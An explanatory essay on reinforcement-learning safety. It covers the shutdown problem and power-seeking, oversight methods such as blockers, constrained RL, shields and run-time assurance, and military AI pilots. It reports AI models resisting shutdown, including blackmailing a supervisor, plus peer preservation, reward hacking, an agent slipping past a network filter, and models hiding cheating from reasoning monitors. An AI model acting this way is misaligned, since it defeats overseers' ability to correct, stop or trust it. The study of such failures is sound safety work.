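Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states: off, in room A or in room B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, so an agent that maximises its long-run reward avoids shutdown in the other four. With 999 other states to settle in, being off would be best in only one case in a thousand.

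The theorem generalises this count. For any reward function, rearranging which states get which rewards produces a set of variants. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any given resting state, at least as many variants favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up there. Shutdown is a resting state that the agent cannot leave, so policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

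Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there. They average the best achievable return over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, leaving out the reward for the starting state:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Staying on is therefore a way of seeking power in this sense.

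"Most" refers to a count of rearrangements, not to the rewards that designers are likely to write. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Their theorems cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, but trained policies in complex environments are rarely optimal. They also leave open when power-seeking agents would take power from people.

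Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a 2023 argument by Krakovna and Kramár, who tried to extend results about optimal agents to trained ones. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the right behaviour in training. They argue that few of these functions favour shutdown in a new situation where the agent has many ways to keep running.

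Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because trained models carry lessons from one situation to another. He says a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good reason not to treat every possible reward as equally likely, but an agent can still learn the wrong lesson, as the CoinRun agent did.

Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that do not care, for its own sake, whether anyone has tampered with the off switch. Under that and other assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if it stays on will reliably prevent people from pressing the switch. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change the agent's preference, because the request is a sign that continuing may be harmful and gives an agent that respects human wishes a reason to comply. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather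 eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. The reply works only if training has produced an agent that respects human wishes, which is the point in dispute.

Another approach, which Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested in grid worlds, is to train an agent to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad reports that their agents learned to choose almost at random how long a run would last, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time that remained. He objects that such agents collect fewer coins overall. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 99, such an agent averages 50, while an ordinary agent learns to take the long run and collect 99. The example also shows the method's benefit, since the extra coins the agent gives up would otherwise be its reason to resist shutdown.

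### Does a trained agent seek reward?

Turner later challenged an assumption behind many of these arguments, that training on reward produces an agent that pursues reward. He already had doubts when he told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that objective maximisation seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing agents with the properties people want. He made his case in an essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

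Turner argues that deep RL agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. On his website, turntrout, he writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The worked update in the first section supports this description, because the reward only scales the change to the model's parameters and the policy need not receive it as an input. The CoinRun agent and Shah's sphere-following agent also ended up pursuing something other than reward.

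If Turner is right, nobody can infer from the reward alone that a drone would attack its operator. The drone's behaviour would depend on which actions training had strengthened and what the policy learned from them.

Turner limits his essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment. An agent that predicts the reward of possible actions and picks the action with the highest prediction does pursue reward, or at least its own estimate of it. Many systems fall between these two types. A policy-gradient agent may also learn to pursue reward if doing so worked throughout training. Language models that cheat on coding tests already choose a high score over a completed task, although a habit of exploiting tests could produce the same behaviour.

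The objection also leaves much of the shutdown argument intact, because an agent can have a reason to stay on without valuing reward. An agent whose goal is to run to the right will get further if nobody switches it off. If Turner is right, the agent's goal is harder to predict, but many of the goals it might have would still be easier to achieve if it stayed on.

### Do current models accept shutdown?

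Since 2025, researchers have tested language models in situations where shutdown conflicts with a task. In one test that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad also discusses a 2026 study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models usually bypassed the shutdown and kept solving problems. A direct instruction to allow shutdown almost eliminated this behaviour in two of them, but the third still resisted in most runs. More forceful wording reduced its resistance to a small fraction of runs.

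The simplest explanation is that the models were trying to finish their work. They had been told to solve the problems but not, at first, that shutdown took priority. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated resistance to shutdown in the three models they tested. According to Thorstad, this remained true when the researchers told the models that a more capable system would replace them. Models with a strong desire to survive should have been less willing to accept shutdown in that case.

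However, under the argument that most goals favour staying on, an agent would avoid shutdown even without a desire to survive, because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. These models appeared to avoid shutdown for that reason. Encouragingly, they usually put a clear instruction ahead of the task. How much this helps in practice depends on whether people can foresee each conflict and word the instruction well enough, and whether the model follows it in conditions unlike the test.

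In "peer preservation", models act to protect other models, which the goal of finishing a task does not readily explain. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California observed more of this behavior when models had information that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggest that models may be imitating human writing, which often shows people protecting one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If imitation is the cause, some resistance to shutdown could come from the examples in that writing rather than from reward.

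These tests cannot show how much RL contributes, because the models had learned from both human text and reward. Some models may also have recognised that the shutdown was not real. Thorstad adds that Schlatter's study covers one kind of task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the thirteen models showed little resistance. He therefore considers it weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Drone operators need a higher standard of reliability, because a stop command that fails even once in a hundred uses could lead to deaths.

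## How can people keep such an agent within bounds?

People use a stop command when an agent is already doing something they do not want. They can act earlier by shaping the reward, blocking dangerous actions during training, or setting limits that the finished policy cannot override. Someone still has to define what counts as dangerous, and the methods differ mainly in how much human time this takes and how much they can guarantee.

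### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used an early form of RLHF to train simulated robots. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time. The method is useful for behaviour like a backflip, which most people can recognise but few could write a formula to score.

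A person who compares an agent's behaviors can correct only what they can see. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand in the same project, meant to grasp an object, instead learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. A learned reward also does not forbid any action. It lowers the score of a dangerous action, but an agent that learns by trial and error may have to take that action, or a similar one, to discover that the score is low.

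### Blocking dangerous actions by hand

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a more direct safeguard. A person watched an agent learn to play Atari games. Whenever the agent chose an action that would cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a supervised-learning model called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over.

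The researchers decided what counted as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with oversight caused no catastrophes and still played well, while agents without it caused more than 10,000 in each game.

A penalty alone was much less effective. When the researchers stopped blocking forbidden actions but kept the penalty, the agent never completely stopped taking them. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking such an action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The likely cause is forgetting, because an agent that stops making a mistake also stops collecting examples of it, and later updates can undo what it learned. When the researchers froze the policy and had it always choose its most probable action, the agent stopped taking forbidden actions.

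Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, which the researchers had declared a catastrophe. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it, which the Blocker did not detect as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to one in 10,000 frames. The agent had found the gap through ordinary exploration, without being trained to defeat the Blocker.

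Saunders and colleagues also worked out the cost in human time:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of a little over four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would enter it only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Supervision therefore takes longer as the agent becomes safer, because the person spends nearly all the time judging harmless observations. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents might need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge, the researchers estimated that supervision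 would take at least a year.

Even these figures come from an easy case. The researchers slowed the games down so that a person could keep up, and chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. A person overseeing a drone flying at speed among buildings would have to keep up in real time, and could face catastrophes that a last-moment correction would not prevent.

Researchers who train physical robots still use human takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several such systems, including one called RLIF that gives the robot a negative reward when a takeover starts. The robot therefore learns from every takeover, even if the operator's correction was clumsy. But it also has an incentive to avoid takeovers, which is harmless only if the easiest way to avoid them is to behave better. In *UniIntervene++*, a second learned agent decides when to take over and when to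 return control, and a human remains as a backstop. This saves labour, but the second agent can miss dangers, just as the Blocker did.

### Limits on cost

A penalty has to compete with the reward, and designers seldom know how large to make it. Constrained RL lets them state a limit instead. They define a cost $c$, such as 1 for each second that a drone spends outside its permitted airspace. Training then looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose average total cost is no more than $d$:

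$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this version to the cost having the same mathematical form as the return. Algorithms built for one therefore adapt easily to the other. The usual approach turns the limit into a price, $\lambda$:

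$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)$$

While the average cost is above $d$, training raises $\lambda$, so each second outside the airspace takes more off the agent's score. When the cost falls below $d$, $\lambda$ falls too. The designers only have to choose the limit, because the algorithm finds the size of the penalty. Safe RLHF applies the same idea to language models. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then limits the average harm.

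A limit on the average still permits individual violations, including serious ones. Suppose the limit $d$ is one second out of bounds per flight, without discounting. A drone meets this limit if it strays for one second on every flight, but also if it stays within bounds for 99 flights and spends 100 seconds over a neighbouring country on the hundredth.

| Drone's behaviour | Average of at most 1 second outside per flight | Any violation on at most 1% of flights | No violation ever |
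|---|---|---|---|
| Strays for 1 second on every flight | Meets it | Fails | Fails |
| Strays for 100 seconds on one flight in 100 | Meets it | Meets it | Fails |
| Strays for 1 second on one flight in 10,000 | Meets it | Meets it | Fails |

Designers can limit the probability of any violation by limiting the average number of unsafe seconds per flight. A flight with a violation has at least one unsafe second, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed that average. Lowering the limit from 1 second to 0.01 therefore guarantees that at most 1 per cent of flights include a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this limit into the cost function. For a run of $T+1$ steps and an acceptable probability $\delta$, an unsafe step has a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ and a safe one has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$. If the average total cost is zero or less, the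 average number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$. With discounting, the guarantee is only approximate unless the designers tighten the limit further.

This method can be stricter than its designers intended. A drone that strays on one flight in 1,000, for 100 seconds each time, averages 0.1 seconds of straying per flight. That exceeds the 0.01-second limit, even though the designers would accept straying on one flight in 100.

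In some tasks, an agent must not break a safety rule even once. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it must never release except on a stable surface. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent that must never exceed a fixed amount of damage per run has to base its actions on the damage so far as well as its current situation.

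The penalty weight $\lambda$ offers no protection while the agent is learning, since it rises only after violations have pushed up the average. This matters little in a simulator, but an aircraft that learns in flight needs a safeguard that works from the first action.

### Shields and backup controllers

A shield is a separate program that prevents unsafe actions regardless of what the agent has learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build one before training from a formal rule and a simplified model of the environment. The rule can cover a sequence of events, such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". The method treats the task as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the environment could force a violation. During training and use, the shield rules out actions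 that could lead to those states. It can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or replace the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe.

Aircraft engineers call a similar arrangement run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a main controller, which may be a learned policy or a human pilot, and a simpler safety mechanism that checks its commands. In the version with a backup controller, a monitor works out whether the aircraft could still recover after the next command. If it could, the command goes through unchanged, and if not, the backup controller takes over.

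Suppose a drone must stay on one side of a boundary and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance at speed $v$ with braking $a$ is $v^2/2a$, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. The monitor checks ten times a second, the drone is 43 metres from the boundary, and the policy proposes to keep flying towards it.

1. After the next tenth of a second, the drone would be 41 metres from the boundary. It could still stop in 40 metres, so the monitor accepts the command.
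2. The policy proposes to continue again. This would leave 39 metres, which is too few, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup controller brakes.
3. The drone stops one metre from the boundary. The monitor can then return control to the policy, or wait until some further condition is met.

At 39 metres the drone would still have been inside its airspace, but no controller could have kept it there. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish between states within the limit and states from which the system can stay within it. The monitor has to keep the system in the second, smaller set. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup controller might fly it in a circle within the limits.

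The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System levels the wings and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's requirements put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To avoid false activations, it waits until no more than about 1.5 seconds remain before it would be too late to recover.

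With this approach, the safety mechanism does not depend on how the learned policy works, so engineers can retrain the policy without verifying the mechanism again, even if the policy's behavior changes greatly. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller. An agent can obey every limit and still pursue the wrong goal, and a drone is not doing its job if the safety mechanism overrides its controller for the whole flight.

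The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model and the sensors. If ice reduces the drone's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop, and a monitor set for 40 will act too late. If the navigation receiver is jammed, the drone could cross the boundary without the monitor detecting it.

Designers of most shields assume they know how likely each outcome is, which Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say is seldom true in practice. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they present a shield that learns a range of plausible probabilities from data and plans for the worst values in that range. Designers set the highest total probability of a violation they will accept, and the shield allows only choices that stay within that limit in the worst case.

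Suppose that in two of 100 trials a gust pushed the drone into a position from which one flight in five ends in a violation. The estimated risk is 2 per cent of 20 per cent, or 0.4 per cent. But the same trials are also compatible with such gusts in 7 per cent of flights, which would make the risk 1.4 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, a shield that relied on the estimate would allow the flight, while a robust shield would forbid it until more data narrowed the range. In the researchers' experiments, shields based on single estimates could break the safety limit, while the robust shields kept to it and allowed higher returns as the data grew. The robust shields' guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and only if the data come from the conditions of use.

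### Limits that nobody can write down

Engineers can write the rule "do not leave this airspace" as an inequality on the drone's position, but they cannot write "do not harm civilians" that way. No sensor measures whether a person is a civilian, and the harm from a strike may depend on who is behind a wall.

Designers can enforce proxy rules, such as never firing within 300 metres of a listed hospital. These rules prevent some harm, but a drone could obey this one and still hit a clinic that opened too recently to be listed.

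Designers can also train a classifier to recognise civilians and have the shield use its output. The shield then guarantees only that the drone acts on the classifier's output. If the classifier misses two civilians in 100, the shield won't protect those two. The miss rate could rise if the policy trains with the classifier in place, because actions the classifier fails to catch can earn reward, as happened in Road Runner. Designers usually rely on a human supervisor for judgements like this.

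### What a supervisor can do in three seconds

A supervisor can approve each action, watch the system with the power to veto, or set limits before it starts. Approval offers the closest control but takes the most attention. A supervisor who reviews 20 proposed actions a minute has three seconds for each. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds to judge a single observation. At 20 a minute, an eight-hour shift involves 9,600 decisions. If one proposal in 100 is wrong and the supervisor catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones, about ten get through each shift.

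A veto takes less effort than approval because the supervisor acts only when something looks wrong. But if the supervisor is distracted, a system subject to veto goes ahead instead of waiting as it would if it needed approval.

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Automation can make this worse. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flying task with reliable instruments, and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, these volunteers missed it more often than those without the aid. They also followed the aid's wrong advice even though the instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this tendency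 to defer to a machine "automation bias".

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents repeat this problem on a larger scale. An agent that writes code or manages files produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop examining what they approve. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills and situational awareness needed to catch mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, since operators are least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

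Mitchell and colleagues add a concern specific to trained systems. If developers count a user's approval as a sign of success, tired users will reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and later versions may become harder to supervise. This is a form of reward hacking that exploits the limits of human attention.

They propose, among other measures, that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and that organisations rotate reviewers and plant known errors in the agent's output to check whether anyone notices. If a supervisor misses four of ten planted errors, for instance, the organisation learns that the supervisor is overlooking errors, which a record of 9,600 approvals would not show. They concede that users may dislike these extra steps.

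Mitchell and colleagues dispute the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is still unfolding. The distinction is fair, but their position paper includes no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from programmers' own accounts and from studies of essay writing, so it supports the claim that supervision weakens better than any claim about how quickly or by how much.

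### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Similar problems led to deaths in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with a weapon that did not use machine learning. The American Patriot air-defence system used rules written by engineers to classify what its radar detected. In March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had not prepared them well to recognise false alarms.

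On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system appeared to show an incoming ballistic missile, and that an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode and fired without an order from the officer. Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired on the radar, killing no one.

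In the Tornado case people decided to fire, and in the F/A-18 case they could in principle have prevented the firing, but neither arrangement saved the aircraft. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one.

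At that ratio, a system that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce 0.4 false alarms for each real missile. Nearly three alarms in ten would be for friendly aircraft, even though the system was right about 99.99 per cent of friendly flights. An operator who had always seen the system classify aircraft correctly would have little reason to expect so many false alarms.

The Patriot cases show that a system still needs good supervision when written rules replace a learned policy. They provide less evidence about how a learned classifier would have performed. It might have made fewer mistakes, but investigators would probably have had more trouble tracing them to a particular rule.

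Setting limits beforehand avoids the worst time pressure. A commander can spend an hour deciding where a drone may fly, for how long and against what kinds of target, and run-time assurance can then enforce the limits that engineers can specify precisely. The supervisor then has fewer decisions to make and more time for each. However, the commander has to anticipate what the drone will encounter, and may not foresee, for example, that a convoy of refugees will arrive a few hours later.

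### Overseeing a training run

People who supervise training can stop the whole run as well as block single actions. Several developers paused training in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused deployment-focused RL training for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

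OpenAI stopped another run on 20 September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. It said it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards.

A pause limits the damage while people look for the cause, but they must still decide what evidence would justify restarting. A company that makes this decision itself is judging its own confidence under commercial pressure. Britain's nuclear and offshore oil industries handle comparable decisions with a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case for an RL run might claim that the agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors would detect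 an attempt within minutes, and that staff could then halt the run. Reviewers could test each claim separately. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised its first alarm eight days after the attack began, which would have disproved a claim of detection within minutes.

To detect misconduct during training, developers rely heavily on the reasoning that language models write before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a second model caught much more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. When they made the second model's verdict part of the reward, the first model continued to cheat under strong optimisation but stopped writing about it. Developers therefore have to choose between penalising bad reasoning and keeping it visible. Even without such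 a penalty, Mitchell and colleagues note, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its actions.

### Doing without the agent

Some researchers would rather not build powerful reward-trained agents at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how probable each one is. Another would answer questions by averaging over those theories. Training would not reward the system for pleasing people or for changing anything outside itself.

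Under the proposal, such a system could also serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another agent's action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Suppose a drone is about to strike a building. The system assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the theory that the building is a weapons store, in which case the chance of harming civilians is 1 per cent. It assigns 10 per cent to the theory that the building is a shelter, in which case the chance is 90 per cent. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 10 per cent, whereas a system that considered only the more likely theory would report 1 per cent. People would still have to explain what they mean by harm, but they could do so in words rather than as an inequality.

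Nobody has shown that a Scientist AI can match the abilities of the best agents, or that its probabilities would be accurate in unfamiliar situations. Its lack of goals also protects people only as long as nobody turns it into an agent. Anyone could do that by asking it which action would most probably achieve some aim and connecting the answer to a machine that carries it out. Bengio and colleagues recognise this risk and want technical safeguards and regulation to accompany the system.

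Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading RL researchers, argue the opposite in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They say that useful human data is running out, and that systems which learn from it cannot discover much beyond what people already know. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated some 100 million more through RL. They expect future agents to learn over months or years from measured results, such as a user's heart rate or exam scores. People's feedback would be used to adjust which measurements count.

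In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. But they also see safety advantages in continued learning. An agent could respond to a broken sensor or to signs that people are worried, and people could gradually correct a bad reward before it did serious damage. Experiments in the physical world would also slow the agent down, since a drug trial takes time however capable the system is.

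The argument about correction assumes that people would notice the problem and that the agent would not resist. Bengio and colleagues doubt both assumptions. Continued learning also makes earlier test results less reliable. The need for slow physical experiments does little to restrain an agent that works entirely in software, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

The two proposals are compatible in one respect, because a Scientist AI could act as the guardrail for an agent that learns from experience. But the agent would then be learning for months or years, and in that time it might find cases that the guardrail misses. The Road Runner agent found a position that its Blocker did not recognise after 16 million frames.

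## Where do armed forces use reinforcement learning, and how has it behaved?

Armed forces have used RL mostly in simulators and on test vehicles. Their researchers and contractors have trained agents to fly fighter jets, protect a ground vehicle from cyber-attacks and plan air missions. Air combat is the best-documented case, because the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a public competition between AI pilots in 2020 and later put such agents in a real jet.

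### The AlphaDogfight Trials

On 20 August 2020, an RL agent called Falco won all five of its simulated dogfights, or close-range air battles, against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger". Heron Systems, a small company, had built Falco for DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, where it had already beaten the agents of seven other teams.

According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron trained Falco for about five weeks on at least 4 billion examples. Falco fought a league of 102 other agents, which had different rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. This variety makes it harder for an agent to win by learning one opponent's habits, as the seeker did in the earlier left-or-right game. Falco's policy did not change during the competition, but Banger could change his tactics between fights.

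The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the laboratory trained its own agents there by self-play. Each new agent fought stored copies of earlier ones and met the stronger copies more often. Once it won often enough, the software stored a copy of it and moved the training one step closer to a full dogfight.

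The simulator had no bullets. An aircraft did damage by keeping its nose within about one degree of its opponent at a distance $d$ of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

$$D(d) = \frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

A shot from 1,000 feet therefore did twice as much damage per second as one from 2,000 feet. An untrained agent almost never holds such an aim, so it would almost never receive a reward. Most published detail on how a team solved this problem comes from Lockheed Martin, whose agent finished second.

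### A reward that led to head-on attacks

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed's agent as three frozen policies and a "selector", also trained by RL, that chose among them ten times a second. One policy tried to stay behind the opponent, and the other two specialised in shooting. The developers based each policy's shaping rewards on advice from pilots.

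The rewards for position depended on two angles, each divided by 180 degrees. The first, $\theta$, is 0 when the agent's nose points straight at the opponent. The second, $\phi$, is 0 when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 1 when it is directly in front. The pursuing policy received

$$r_{\text{pursuit}} = (\theta-2)\,S(\phi) - \theta + 1, \qquad S(\phi)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-18(\phi-0.5)}}$$

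The shooting policies received $-\theta^{4/9}$ instead, which does not include $\phi$. The table gives both rewards for an agent that is aiming perfectly.

| Agent's position | Pursuing policy | Shooting policies |
|---|---|---|
| Directly behind the opponent | +1 | 0 |
| Level with its side | 0 | 0 |
| Directly in front, nose to nose | −1 | 0 |

The shooting policies' formula can give a value no higher than zero, so it provided no incentive to attack from behind rather than from another direction. Pope and colleagues confirm that these policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Other terms rewarded an agent for having the opponent in its sights and penalised it for being in the opponent's. In a symmetrical head-on duel, the reward and penalty roughly cancel, so the aircraft that holds its aim more steadily has the advantage.

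Falco was better at holding its aim. Its lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that Falco changed its controls about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to change theirs 50 times, and that its smoother flying won many nose-to-nose exchanges with Lockheed's agent. DeMay and colleagues attribute Falco's victory over the other agents to accurate forward gun attacks.

Human pilots do not practise such attacks, because US training rules forbid them to pass within 500 feet of each other or to fire from more than 135 degrees off the opponent's tail. The simulator did not enforce these limits, and DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, said both aircraft routinely broke them. The Washington Times (2024), drawing on a DARPA video, reported that Heron's agent had not learned to follow safety rules. Banger said that years of obeying the rules had made him reluctant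 to fly so close, and that the AI could exploit this.

The rules would not apply in a real battle, and Banger said he would welcome an autonomous aircraft that took head-on shots at an enemy. Such shots become a problem if the reward does not account for their risks. The reward for Lockheed's shooting policies covered aim, gunfire and minimum altitude but not collisions. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping rewards often encourage unintended behaviour, and preferred to train their own agents on gradually harder tasks.

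### What the five wins show

The earlier formula for clean test records also applies to a winning streak. Five wins in five independent fights would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a loss rate above 45 per cent. These fights were not independent, because the same pilot took part in all five and was learning as he went.

In the last fight, Banger moved the combat down towards the minimum altitude. Earlier versions of Heron's agent had broken that limit in almost half of defensive situations, but Heron had since removed the habit through training. Banger survived longer than in the earlier fights but still lost. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that he did not fire a shot in any of the five fights. It also reports that Heron's agent had 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs, which is stronger evidence of its skill in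 the simulator than the five fights are.

The conditions favoured the agents. They received both aircraft's position, speed and orientation without sensor error, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Banger saw similar information through a virtual-reality headset, but he had to interpret it. However, he did not have to endure the g-forces that hard turns cause in a real jet.

DARPA's summary, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), quotes Javorsek as saying the AI won "in this limited environment". He was more cautious in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), saying the agent might have been using "some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. The box-surfing seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game had exploited an artifact of this kind. Nobody could rule this out for the dogfights without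 flying a real aircraft.

Moving an agent to another computer can change what it does. Pope and colleagues ran an identical network on two types of graphics processor, and the outputs differed by about 0.000001. The agent made 50 decisions a second, so the differences built up until some wins became losses. The team reduced the problem by cutting the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its outputs to two. A frozen policy is therefore fully repeatable only if engineers also control the hardware and software it runs on.

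### The X-62A flights

The AlphaDogfight Trials were preparation for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. In December 2022, ACE agents from four developers flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 also known as VISTA. Their opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulator.

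By September 2023, the team had made 21 test flights and moved on to dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in just over a second. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

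Officials would not disclose whether the AI or the human pilot won. According to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), the program manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that the agents "performed well" but that gaps remained between simulation and flight. Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the test pilot school, said the agents sometimes behaved in ways the team did not expect.

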